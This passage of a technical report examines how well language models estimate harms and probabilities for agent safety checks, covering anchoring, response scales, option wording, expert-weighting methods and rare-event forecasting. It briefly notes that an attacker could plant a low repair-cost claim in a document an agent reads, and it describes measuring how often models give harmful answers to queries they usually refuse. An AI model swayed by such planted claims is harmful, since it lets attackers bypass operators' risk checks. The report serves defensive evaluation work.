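| Exact match (%) | 77.3 | 70.7 | 63.3 |
| Too urgent (%) | 5.3 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
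| Not urgent enough (%) | 4.7 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| Not urgent enough, high-risk cases (%) | 8.0 | 16.0 | 22.0 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

Part of the improvement may come from the scenarios, which are tidier than hospital records. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* reports that in earlier studies, agreement between models and human raters ranged from a kappa of 0.125 to 0.899. Gemini and Grok more often rated a case too mild than too serious, the opposite of the pattern on software flaws. All three models underrated high-risk cases more often than cases overall. Some of that difference is unavoidable, because a wrong rating of a top-level case can only be too low.

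Both studies used human judgement as the standard, so they don't show whether the models' ratings predicted what happened to patients. There is even less evidence for agents, as there seems to be no published study that compares a model's severity ratings or loss estimates with actual losses from incidents. The ransomware study with simulated experts also had no real losses to compare with, and its two models' estimates of the number of attackers differed severalfold. A company could make this comparison using its own incident records.

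### Whether ratings grow with the number of people harmed

A rating used as H should be ten times as high when ten times as many people suffer the same harm. People's own judgments often don't scale this way. In a well-known survey, people said they would pay about $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 for 20,000 birds and $88 for 200,000.

An informal early test, *does chat gpt display scope insensitivity*, found the same weakness in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The tester asked what share of its revenue a company should spend on a problem that made each affected employee lose a day of work per week. The model gave the same answer whenever the problem affected more than a quarter of the workforce. But when the tester asked about all the different shares of the workforce in one chat, the answers rose with the share affected.

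Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, found a similar contrast in newer models. They asked the models to rate how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, then fitted a curve in which the rating is proportional to the amount raised to a power ρ. If ρ is 1, a loss ten times as large gets a rating ten times as high. When nine models rated each amount in a separate prompt, ρ was between 0.01 and 0.37, so a tenfold larger loss multiplied the rating by only 1.02 to 2.3. When two of the models rated all the amounts together, ρ was between 0.87 and 0.98, so a tenfold larger loss multiplied the rating by 7.4 to 9.5.

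Feelings about £12 are a poor measure of the size of a harm, and people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the amount of money either. The same model can give nearly flat ratings or nearly proportional ones, depending on whether it sees other amounts. An operator who needs ratings could therefore show the model several past incidents of known cost and ask it to rate the new action alongside them. The choice of scale still matters. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), changing one feature of the scale moved about 20% of texts into a different category.

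*Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) comes closest to testing this with human victims. Sixteen models read about a crisis with between one and 3,000,000 victims and decided how much of $5 to donate. Raiyan reports "perfect quantity neglect", meaning that the number of victims made no difference to the donations. However, the test can't show whether models would estimate the harm correctly, because donations were capped at $5. A model that gives $1 for one victim can't give a million times as much for a million victims, and in a related experiment two models gave the full $5 every time.

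That related experiment also showed that a personal story can affect a decision. On average, models gave $4.06 when they read about a named victim and $3.79 when they read statistics about a large group, though GPT-5.2 gave more to the group. Asking models to reason step by step strengthened the preference for the named victim. Only instructions to think about lives saved per dollar reliably removed it.

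*Utility Engineering* (2025) had models choose between pairs of outcomes instead of rating them, then estimated the value these choices implied for different numbers of lives or goods. A logarithmic curve often fitted the estimates very well. On such a curve, going from 100 lives to 1,000 adds the same value as going from 10 to 100, although it involves ten times as many additional lives.

A model with values like these would still rank more deaths as worse, but its values would distort an expected-harm calculation. Suppose a designer used ln(N) as the size of a harm that kills N people. A 10% chance of 10 deaths would score 0.1 × 2.3 = 0.23, and a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths would score 0.01 × 6.9 = 0.07. The second risk would score lower, even though it would cause ten times as many deaths on average.

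A good test would ask current models to estimate total harm on a scale with no upper limit, changing only the number of people affected. No such test seems to exist. Until one does, an operator can ask the model how many people an action could affect and how much each would lose, then multiply the two with ordinary code, so that the total doesn't depend on whether the model scales harm correctly with the number of people.

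## Do anchors, response scales and wording shift the estimate?

A request to run a database migration might mention ticket 4,812, a table with 2 million rows and last month's $180,000 outage. Figures like these can shift a model's estimate of the risk even when they are irrelevant to it. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, and they studied it in people long before anyone tested it in language models. The response scale and the names of the answer options can also shift the estimate.

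### Anchoring in people

In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which a wheel of fortune stopped at 10 for some participants and at 65 for others. Participants first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65, even though the number gave them no information about the percentage.

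Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, describe a standard way to measure the effect. A calibration group first estimates each quantity without an anchor. The 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates become the low and high anchors for new participants. One of the questions, which *What have I just done?* recounts, was the length of the Mississippi, with anchors of 70 and 2,000 miles. The anchoring index is

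(median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and an index of 1 means they moved the estimates as far apart as the anchors themselves. For the wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 0.36.

Psychologists still disagree about what causes anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust too little. In a later version, people adjust step by step and stop at the first value that seems plausible, so a low anchor leaves them at the bottom of their plausible range. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence for this one-directional adjustment. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) attributes part of the effect to a dislike of large adjustments. Other researchers think the question containing the anchor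 brings to mind facts that fit it, which then influence the estimate.

### Changed beliefs and changed scales

Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed in 2012 that an anchor often changes how people use the response scale without changing what they believe, which they call scale distortion. Suppose someone has a rough sense of how heavy a giraffe is and has to express it in pounds. A pound seems like a larger unit after they think about 800 pounds than after they think about 2,100 pounds, so fewer pounds seem enough to match the giraffe. They therefore give a lower estimate without imagining a lighter animal.

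They test this by asking for related judgements on other scales. If the anchor made the giraffe seem lighter, people should give lower weights on any scale, but if it affected only their use of pounds, only the answers in pounds should move. Frederick and Mochon found that an anchor changed answers on its own scale but did not carry over to related judgements on similar scales, as the second explanation predicts. They also found that an anchor affected estimates of a camera's price about equally whether people had first compared the number with the price of a camera or of a GPS device, which suggests that the number mattered more than the comparison.

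*Anchoring without scale distortion* reports evidence against scale distortion theory. Participants considered an anchor, answered twelve questions about other values on the same scale, and then made their estimate. If the most recent numbers determined how large or small values on the scale seem, those twelve questions should have overridden the anchor. But the anchor still influenced the estimate, and the number considered just before the estimate had little effect.

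The theory is relevant to whether a safety system should ask for harm in dollars or deaths, or as a score out of ten. Frederick and Mochon think even objective units such as pounds and metres can be distorted, so asking for dollars would not prevent distortion. But an operator can compare dollar estimates with the final repair bills and correct a consistent bias. A severity score of 7 has no outside measure to compare it with, so nobody can tell whether it represents the same damage after one prompt as after another.

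The error affects the decision whether the model's underlying belief has changed or only its use of dollars. Estimating a $12,000 failure at $6,000 halves the calculated expected harm, even if the belief is sound. But the remedy depends on the cause. If only the use of dollars has changed, the operator could instead ask which past incident the failure would most resemble and look up that incident's cost. If the belief has changed, that answer will be wrong too.

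### Anchoring in language models

Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, repeated the wheel-of-fortune design on six small, older models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, with new questions such as what share of United Nations members are Asian countries. Valencia-Clavijo calculated each model's average answer from the probabilities it gave to every answer from 0% to 100%, rather than asking for a written answer. Changing the anchor from 10 to 65 raised the estimates by a median of 7.17 percentage points across the models, an index of 0.13. Llama-2-7B's estimates varied most and sometimes moved in the opposite direction to the anchor.

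The study also measured how much the anchor contributed to the probability of each answer. It divided each prompt into four parts, one of them the anchor, and compared the answer's log-probability with and without the anchor for all eight combinations of the other three parts. The average difference is called the anchor's Banzhaf value. In GPT-Neo-125M, the higher anchor often raised the estimate but lowered the Banzhaf value, so an operator can't rely on such attributions to show whether a number will raise or lower the estimate.

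In June 2026, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman published a more detailed study of the models' internal activity, *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine possible values, ranging from a low anchor to a high one. Before each question, they placed a sentence about a slot machine showing one of the anchors. In the control prompt, a string of Xs replaced the number.

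Low anchors lowered the average answer and high anchors raised it in all four models. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the low anchor lowered the answer by 14% of the range of options and the high anchor raised it by 20%. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the shifts were 6% and 2%. In the version of Qwen without instruction tuning, they were 11% and 13%, smaller than in the tuned version.

Owusu and colleagues then looked for the connections inside each model that carried the effect. They measured the model's score for the correct option minus its score for the anchor's option, and this difference fell when the anchor was present. Next they ran the control prompt but replaced its internal activity with activity from the anchored prompt, except in selected connections. If those connections carry the effect, keeping them unchanged should restore most of the lost difference. Their best method of choosing connections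 scored between 0.92 and 0.97 for recovery, averaged over selections of different sizes, where 1 is complete recovery. Low and high anchors acted through nearly the same layers in each model. The irrelevant number therefore changed how strongly the model favoured each answer before it produced any text.

Owusu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models followed anchors when their confidence was low and resisted them when it was high, whether or not their answers were otherwise accurate. Published figures for the cost of a failed migration are rare, so a model may have little confidence in its estimate of that cost and follow an anchor.

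Jev was much less sensitive to an anchor than people were in the one direct comparison. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, adapted an experiment in which legal professionals rolled two dice before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter. The professionals' average sentence was 5.28 months after a total of 3 and 7.81 months after a total of 9. Jev read the same kind of case after a line of text giving the dice total, and scored the appropriate punishment on a scale from 3 to 9 months. Its averages for the same two totals were 6.25 and 6.55 months, a difference of 0.30 months, compared with 2.53 for the professionals. Jev's sentences fell as the total went from 2 to 4 and generally rose from 5 onwards.

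Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, ran a preregistered study, which means that the hypotheses and analysis were fixed before the main data came in. For each of 50 factual questions, the low anchor was the true value divided by 1.5 and the high anchor was the true value multiplied by 1.5. The prompt attributed the number either to an unrelated random-number generator or to a "reliable reference source". Since the quantities differed greatly in size, Jhang used logarithms in the index:

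[ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)].

With random numbers as anchors, Qwen3-8B had an average index of 0.946. At that index, if the true value was $12,000, an anchor of $18,000 would produce an estimate 2.15 times as high as an anchor of $8,000 would, close to the 2.25-fold difference between the anchors themselves. The index for gpt-oss-120b was 0.039, so the same anchors would produce estimates only 3% apart. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small indexes, but GPT-6.1 Sol often already knew the answers, so its result is weak evidence of how anchors would affect it when it has to guess.

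| Who gave the estimates | Source of the irrelevant number | Approximate index |
|---|---|---|
| People | wheel of fortune | 0.36 |
| Legal professionals | dice | 0.42 |
| Jev | dice | 0.05 |
| Six small models, median | wheel or similar device | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | slot machine | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | slot machine | 0.34 |
| gpt-oss-120b | random-number generator | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-8B | random-number generator | 0.95 |

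The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, and the dice figures are months divided by points on the dice. Still, the models range from almost no anchoring to almost complete anchoring, so an operator can't assume that a result for one model holds for another. None of the four studies of models used a second scale for the same case, so they can't show whether the anchors changed the models' estimates of the quantity or only how the models used the numbers.

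### When following a number is rational

A number from a good source is evidence, and a model that ignored it would often do worse. Suppose a model's own estimate of the cost is $12,000 and the company's insurer says $50,000. If both tend to be wrong by independent, bell-shaped errors on a logarithmic scale, with standard deviations σ₁ for the model and σ₂ for the insurer, the best combined estimate lies a fraction

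w = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

of the way from the model's figure to the insurer's. If the two are equally reliable, w is 0.5 and the combined estimate is about $24,500. If the insurer's errors are half as large, w is 0.8 and the estimate is about $37,600. A random number carries no information about the cost, so its weight should be 0.

On this reasoning, a logarithmic index of 0.5 can be exactly right when the number comes from a reliable source and badly wrong when it comes from a slot machine. Jhang therefore subtracted the index for random numbers from the index for the same numbers with a reliable source. A larger difference means the model distinguishes better between the two descriptions. Models varied in how they responded to the descriptions. The difference doesn't measure accuracy, because the "reliable" figures were also wrong by a factor of 1.5, and a model that could produce the true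 value without help would have been right to ignore both.

An agent often cannot check the description it is given. Someone who wants a migration to go through quickly can write "similar migrations have cost under $500 to repair", and an attacker can plant the same sentence in a document the agent reads. An operator can limit the effect of such claims by having ordinary code insert the failure rate and typical repair cost from the company's own records, and by keeping other people's estimates out of the prompt.

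### Round numbers and response scales

Language models use very few of the 101 whole numbers on a scale from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer exam questions, maths problems and questions about common misconceptions, and to state their confidence as a whole number. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its confidence ratings, and no model used more than 28 different values.

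Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 in 68% of cases and was right in only 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95 and was right in 85% of those cases. If a model were wrong as often as Gemini when it gave 100 for "this migration is safe", the agent would calculate an expected harm of zero for those migrations, even though about a fifth of them would fail.

Dai and Wang then changed the response scale. They measured "metacognitive efficiency", which is how well the confidence figures separate right answers from wrong ones, relative to what the model's performance on the task would allow. A value of 1 means the figures capture all the available information.

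| Scale | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| 0–10 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 0–20 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| 0–50 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 0–100 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 60–100 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| 3–38 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The 0–20 scale worked best for every model tested, including a seventh added for this comparison. For GPT-5.2, the gain over the 0–100 scale was small but persisted when the wording and the randomness of its answers were changed. On the 60–100 scale, where 60 meant "no confidence", the models still gave numbers close to 100. On the 3–38 scale, up to 21% of answers fell clearly outside the permitted range. The models evidently tended to give certain numbers regardless of what those numbers meant on the scale.

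Jhang's results seem to conflict with this. In a preregistered test on four models, replacing a 0–100 scale with 0–13 or 0–15 raised the average error by 6.8 to 11.5 percentage points. Error rose even though, when the question gave its data as percentages, the models repeated a number from it in under 2% of cases on the smaller scales, compared with 31% on the 0–100 scale. In an earlier exploratory round, however, Qwen3-8B's error on one kind of problem fell from 33 points on the 0–100 scale to 21 on 0–13.

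Dai and Wang tested whether confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, while Jhang tested whether a probability matched a correct value that the models could have calculated. The scales' endpoints may also matter, because a point on a 0–20 scale is 5%, but a point on a 0–13 scale is about 7.7%, which is awkward to convert. An operator who only wants to rank cases could reasonably try a 0–20 scale, but one who will multiply the answer by a loss has less reason to switch from percentages.

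### The smallest probability a scale can express

The 0–20 scale is too coarse for rare harms, since its lowest answer above zero is 0.05, or 100 times the migration's threshold of 0.0005. The lowest value on Jev's grid, 0.01, is still 20 times the threshold.

Rafe and Das prove that such a grid makes good calibration impossible for rare events. A calibrated model's average probability equals the event's actual rate, but Jev's average can't be below 0.01. If migrations fail at a rate of 0.0005, its ECE is at least 0.01 − 0.0005 = 0.0095, and it overstates the average expected harm at least twentyfold, however well it ranks the scripts.

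Adding zero to the grid wouldn't help much. If the possible answers were 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, the model would have to answer 0 for at least 95% of migrations to keep the average down to 0.0005 (1 − 0.0005 / 0.01 = 0.95). The agent would then send none of those migrations to review.

In the Texas crash reports that Rafe and Das coded with Jev, 80% of the average probability that a report mentioned a pregnancy came from reports given the minimum score of 0.01. The average therefore mostly reflected the scale's minimum. An operator could instead ask a language model for a frequency, such as "one failure in how many migrations?", which makes it easy to express a probability like 1 in 2,000. None of these studies tested whether models answer that question well.

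### Option names, order and framing

Ambiguous wording can make a model answer the wrong question. In one case, simulated experts misread what a ransom figure referred to. Clear wording can also cause problems. In a typed decision model, where each option has a short name and a definition, an operator might define "yes" as "a human should inspect this run" and "no" as "no human attention is warranted".

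Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, swapped such definitions and changed nothing else, so that "yes" meant no inspection was needed. A model that follows the definitions should switch its answer from "yes" to "no", which keeps the decision the same. They tested this on 1,200 questions about invoices, records of agents' work, security alerts and customer service.

The swap changed Jev's decision on 32.5% of the questions, and its AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.581. With the names "0" and "1", the same swap changed only 2.1% of decisions, and repeating an identical request changed at most 1.3%. Laya's AUROC fell further, from 0.938 to 0.232, so it ranked most cases backwards, and no choice of threshold could have corrected that. Every answer was still one of the permitted options, so checking only for valid output would not have revealed the problem.

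Few operators would define "yes" as "no" on purpose, but they could easily create milder conflicts by accident. For example, "pass" might mean "let the command run" in one part of a system and "pass the command to an engineer" in another. Someone might also change a yes/no question from "Is this migration safe?" to "Does this migration need review?" and forget to update the definitions of "yes" and "no".

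The order of the options can also affect the answer. Reordering them made no difference to Jev's score on exam questions, but Imperatrice and colleagues found a large effect when Jev chose between a safety programme that eliminated a small risk and one that prevented more harm overall. Jev chose the programme that prevented more harm in 99.6% of responses when it was listed second and in 65.6% when it was listed first.

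Framing changed Jev's probabilities far more often than its choices. In one classic problem, describing the outcomes as losses instead of gains raised the probability of the risky option by 34 percentage points on average, although Jev still nearly always chose the safe one. In an adapted version, the same change lowered that probability by 11 points, so an operator can't correct for a loss framing by subtracting a fixed amount.

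Another test asked whether to invest more money in a poor project. Jev answered "no" in all 2,000 responses, but in the original version, mentioning money already spent raised the probability of "yes" from 1% to between 6% and 7%. This shift would not affect a program that takes the most likely answer, but it would change the decision of an agent with an action threshold of 5%. Testing only the chosen answers can therefore miss shifts that change a safety system's decisions.

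### Remedies with a measured effect

Neutral option names worked well for Jev and did not lower its accuracy. Before any definitions were swapped, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on "yes" cases and on "no" cases) was 71.5% with neutral names and 71.1% with "yes"/"no" and "true"/"false". Random strings such as "xg6a6" worked equally well. Neutral names don't suit every model, though. Open-Jev changed 26% of its decisions when Sun and colleagues swapped the definitions of "A" and "B". On questions with three to sixteen options, replacing the original names with letters cut Laya's accuracy from 56% to 28%.

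Asking a model for several estimates is a popular remedy because averaging a person's repeated guesses can improve accuracy. Jhang tested this remedy with four models on two kinds of problem. The first required combining a base rate with a test result. For example, if 1% of scripts are faulty and a check flags 90% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones, the probability that a flagged script is faulty is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099) = 8.3%. The second described two groups by either their success rates or their failure rates and asked for the overall success rate, which is the same in both versions. The table gives average errors in percentage points.

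| Request | Base-rate problems | Success/failure problems | Gap between the two wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| Short step-by-step arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Asking for weights as well as estimates raised all three errors by 2 to 4 points. When Jhang ignored the weights and averaged the same estimates equally, the errors changed by less than 0.1 points, so the request for weights had apparently led the models to produce worse estimates. Even so, the weighted format had lower error than a direct answer on the success/failure problems, mostly because one model, Gemma 4, did very badly when answering directly.

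Asking for five weighted estimates also affected anchoring differently across models. Qwen3-8B's anchoring index for random numbers fell from 0.946 to 0.338, but gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0.039 to 0.197. An operator who adopted the format for gpt-oss-120b because it reduced anchoring in Qwen3-8B would make gpt-oss-120b more suggestible.

Step-by-step arithmetic helped most, but these problems contained every number needed for the answer. A migration request doesn't include the script's probability of failure. If the operator has a base rate and a test's error rates, ordinary code can do the calculation without a model.

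Jhang asked for the probabilities of three options, exactly one of which must be true. When the request required the probabilities to add up to 100%, the average error was 8.7 points. Dropping that requirement and rescaling the answers afterwards reduced the error to 7.4 points. Asking about each option in a separate request and then rescaling gave an error of 7.0 points, which was not significantly better and took three times as many calls.

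Telling a model to ignore a number is less dependable. Jhang cites a study in which anchoring persisted in strong GPT models despite such instructions. Jhang also ran a related experiment in which models learned how an everyday situation had turned out, then estimated how likely that outcome had seemed beforehand. Telling Claude Sonnet 5.5 to set the outcome aside lowered its estimates by 3.9 points. But with that instruction, four of the tested configurations rated the outcome as less likely, on average, than they had before learning of it. Gemini 3.8 Flash at its high reasoning setting rated it 4.0 points lower. Jhang doesn't identify the cause, but if an instruction overcorrects, the operator has a new bias to correct.

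Deleting an irrelevant number removes its influence completely, if the operator can tell which numbers are irrelevant. Ticket numbers and timestamps are easy to strip with ordinary code. A table's row count is harder to judge, because migrating 2 million rows may be riskier than migrating 2,000.

An operator can test whether a detail shifts the estimate by running the same past requests twice and changing only that detail, such as the ticket number or the order of the options. The test does not require recorded outcomes. The most useful result is the share of requests whose estimates fall on opposite sides of the action threshold in the two runs, compared with the share that do so when the operator repeats the requests unchanged.

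## Does success on test questions carry over to rare harms?

Suppose a model estimates the costs of twenty past software failures well enough to pass Cooke's test. The operator then asks it about something that has never happened at the company, such as an agent deleting the customer database and its backups. The case for testing models the way experts are tested depends on the assumption that a good result on the past failures makes the new estimate more trustworthy.

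Researchers have tested a weaker form of this assumption with human experts and found that those who do well on some seed questions tend to do well on others. It is much harder to check whether they also do well on the target questions, because analysts mostly consult experts about quantities that nobody can observe.

### Evidence from human panels

In 2008, Cooke and Louis Goossens published the results of 45 expert panels. Weighting the experts by performance gave better scores than weighting them equally, but the scores came from the same seed questions used to set the weights. To test whether the weights would also help with new questions, Robert Clemen took 14 of the panels, removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and compared the two methods' predictions for the missing question. Performance weighting did better in nine of the 14 panels. If the methods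 were equally good, a result at least that favourable would occur about 21% of the time.

Colson and Cooke (2017) argue in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that cross-validation that removes one question at a time is biased against weighting experts by their performance. Suppose one expert says a coin lands heads 80% of the time and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts deserve equal weight, and their average probability for tails is 0.5. Removing one tail leaves an extra head, so the first expert gets four times the weight of the second. The combined probability of tails drops to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the analyst then scores this estimate on the removed tail. Removing a head causes the opposite error, so the weighted estimate is too low for whichever outcome was removed.

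Colson and Cooke held back more questions at once. In 33 panels from 2006 to 2015, they used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights, scored the result on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights had the higher combined score (statistical accuracy multiplied by information) in 26 panels, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the collection to 49 panels, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Performance weights did better in 42 of them.

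On average, performance weights had the advantage because they gave narrower ranges. Their statistical accuracy on the held-back questions was slightly worse, at 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights, so someone who mainly wants ranges that contain the truth could still prefer equal weights. The combined score is also the classical model's own measure of success, and Cooke is an author of both papers. Of two analyses by other researchers, one found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 of the older panels, and the other found none across 40. Colson and Cooke report, however, that those researchers' figures don't match the standard software's.

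Part of the benefit doesn't require seed questions. Cooke and colleagues compared single best estimates as well as ranges. Averaging the experts' medians gave a typical error 1.65 times as large as the performance-weighted method did, and 1.46 times as large as averaging the experts' whole distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result. An operator who combines several models should therefore ask each for percentiles and average the distributions, even without any records to test the models on.

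Weighting experts by performance would be pointless if they differed only by luck. To test this, Cooke and colleagues randomly reassigned each panel's answers to each seed question among imaginary experts, 1,000 times per panel. If only luck separated the experts, the real experts' average statistical accuracy should have been in the top 5% of the shuffled results in two or three of the 49 panels. It was that high in 20 of them. An operator with several models could shuffle their answers in the same way before deciding whether to trust some more than others.

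The shuffling test shows that some experts are consistently better across a set of seed questions. Cooke and colleagues warn that this advantage might not carry over to the target questions if it arose from something particular to the seed questions. The weights can also be unstable. They recalculated the weights for a 2018 ice-sheet panel of 20 experts, using every possible group of 13 of its 16 seed questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them that weight ranged from zero to 100%. The results therefore support weighting experts by performance in general, but not the exact weights in any one study.

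Weighting helped most when the panel included a very accurate expert. When the best expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.5, the weighted combination typically scored 2.1 times as high as equal weights, compared with 1.2 times in the other panels. Language models often give ranges that are far too narrow. Weighting can't fix this if every model on the panel is badly overconfident, although seed questions can reveal the problem.

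### What makes a good seed question

Hanea and Nane rank seed questions by subject and by whether the answer exists yet. For a company that wants to know what a failed migration would cost, the four types might look like this.

| | Answer still to come | Answer already on record |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject | Cost of next month's failed migrations (best) | Cost of last year's failed migrations (acceptable) |
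| Neighbouring subject | Cost of next month's server outages (acceptable) | Cost of last year's server outages (last resort) |

Hanea and Nane write that nobody yet knows how well experts can extend their knowledge to a neighbouring subject. Changing the type of task can matter too. They cite two studies in which experts who gave good percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how strongly the quantities depended on each other.

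Seed questions should also test more than recall. If the cost of a failed migration depends on downtime, lost records and how many customers leave, the seed questions should require the model to weigh several uncertain factors together too. A question about the list price of a database licence would only test whether the model remembers it.

Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions. Hanea and Nane suggest at least 15, based on experience rather than experiments, for sessions with up to 35 target questions because people get tired. Fatigue doesn't limit a model, so the limit on seed questions is how many suitable answers the operator has.

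Even a test with 30 questions can pass seriously overconfident experts. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated experts whose 90% ranges were only 65% as wide as they should have been and so contained just over 70% of the true values. With 30 unrelated seed questions and a limit of 0.05, Cooke's test passed 35% of these experts.

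### Why related questions carry less information

Calleo's main subject is seed questions whose answers share a cause. Suppose an engineer estimates the costs of ten software failures from a year when contractors' rates unexpectedly doubled. Most of the true costs will be above the engineer's medians, and several will be above the 95th percentiles. The classical model treats these as separate mistakes, although the engineer may have been wrong only about contractors' rates.

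The correction replaces the number of seed questions, N, with an effective number:

effective N = N / design effect.

The design effect is 1 when the questions are unrelated and rises as they become more alike. In the earlier example, the overconfident engineer's ten answers gave a test statistic of 15.0 and a statistical accuracy of 0.002. With a design effect of 2, the ten questions count as five, so the statistic falls to 7.5 and statistical accuracy rises to 0.057, just above the usual limit of 0.05. It rises only because the evidence against the engineer's ranges is weaker, since the ranges themselves haven't changed.

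To estimate the design effect with Calleo's method, the analyst records features of each question, such as the quantity, region and period. The analyst then checks whether the true answers to questions with more features in common fall at similar points in an expert's distributions, and fits a correlation that weakens as the questions become less alike. A more accurate version then simulates calibrated experts answering questions with that correlation. The corrected score is the share of simulated experts who do at least as badly as the real expert.

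In Calleo's simulations with strongly related questions, the original test should have failed 5% of perfectly calibrated experts. It failed 26% when there were 30 questions and 62% when there were 100. The corrected test failed 8% and 11%, respectively. Adding questions of the same kind eventually stops helping. If every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number of questions gives no more information than about 15 independent ones.

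Calleo also applied the correction to three real panels, on political violence, terrorism and oil markets. Their 21, 18 and 20 seed questions provided only about as much information as 11, 13 and 11 independent ones. These figures depend on how the analyst measures similarity, and other reasonable choices gave values from about 8 to 15. The method can't distinguish a surprise that affected every question from a lasting bias in the expert, because both push all the answers in the same direction. Only outside information, such as records from other years, can separate them.

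The correction didn't improve the combined estimates in Calleo's simulations, and sometimes made them slightly worse. The uncorrected score penalised every expert too heavily, but it usually penalised the bad ones most. The correction is more useful for deciding whether an expert has really failed the test.

Related questions can also make performance weights look better than they are. If an analyst splits the questions at random, related ones may be used both to set the weights and to test them. An expert who happened to guess right about contractors' rates would then do well on both sets. Colson and Cooke, and Cooke and colleagues, used every possible split, so their results may partly reflect this overlap. Calleo recommends keeping related questions together. A company could set its weights on one year's incidents and test them on the next year's.

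### Problems peculiar to language models

A model may have read a seed question's answer during training, and a good remedy is to use private figures or ones newer than its training data. The operator also has to turn off web search or filter the results by date. The vendor's next model may have trained on today's public figures, so the operator needs a steady supply of new ones.

A vendor can also change a model without changing its name, which makes earlier test results out of date. Some vendors offer fixed versions. Where they don't, the operator can ask the same seed questions every week and compare the answers. If the ranges shift by more than they usually do between repeated runs, the model has probably changed and needs a new test. That test should use recent questions, because the new version may have learned the answers to the old ones.

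The hardest problem to fix is that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If n estimates have equally large errors and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, averaging them reduces the error as much as averaging this many independent estimates would:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.8, five copies count as only 5 / 4.2 = 1.2 independent estimates, and even a thousand would count as only 1.25. Lorenz and Fritz found that giving the copies different personas helps little. Models from different developers may have lower correlations, but they learn from much of the same text and often get the same cases wrong. The operator can estimate the correlation from the models' errors on seed questions and give their agreement less weight, but can't make them independent.

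### Seeds for a harm that has never happened

A company that has never lost its database and backups cannot ask a seed question about the past cost of losing them. It can ask about related events with known results, including near misses, such as a deletion that an engineer stopped in time. It can also ask about simulated incidents, in which engineers run faulty scripts on a copy of the database and record how long recovery takes, and about failures of single components, such as how often a backup fails to restore.

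All of these are neighbouring subjects in Hanea and Nane's sense, and each differs from the real disaster in a way that could matter. Near misses come from cases where a safeguard worked, so they provide little evidence about what happens when every safeguard fails. A simulation includes only the problems its designers thought to include.

Component failures can mislead when they have a common cause. Suppose 2% of migration scripts contain a dangerous fault, automated tests miss 10% of those faults, and backups fail to restore 5% of the time. If these failures are independent, the chance of losing the data is

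0.02 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.0001,

or one in 10,000. But suppose the faults that get past the tests also tend to corrupt the backups, so that restoration fails half the time in those cases. The chance is then 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.001, ten times as high. A model could answer every seed question about tests and backups correctly and still miss this connection. It would be a failure to judge dependence, which is the skill that didn't carry over in the studies Hanea and Nane cite.

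The company could look for such connections by running faulty migrations on a copy of the whole system and then trying to restore the backups. This would make the estimate more credible, but only for the faults that were tested. However well the model did on its seed questions, the company would still be assuming that the estimate holds for a kind of failure nobody has seen.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from measurements

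For some rare events, an operator can measure a model's behaviour instead of asking for an opinion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used small tests to forecast how often a model would give harmful answers to a much larger number of queries. Their method relies on variation in a model's answers to the same query. A query that the model usually refuses might get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. They call that chance the query's elicitation probability. A developer can measure it even if the test never produces a harmful answer, by computing the probability of a particular output from the model's token probabilities.

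The forecast has five steps.

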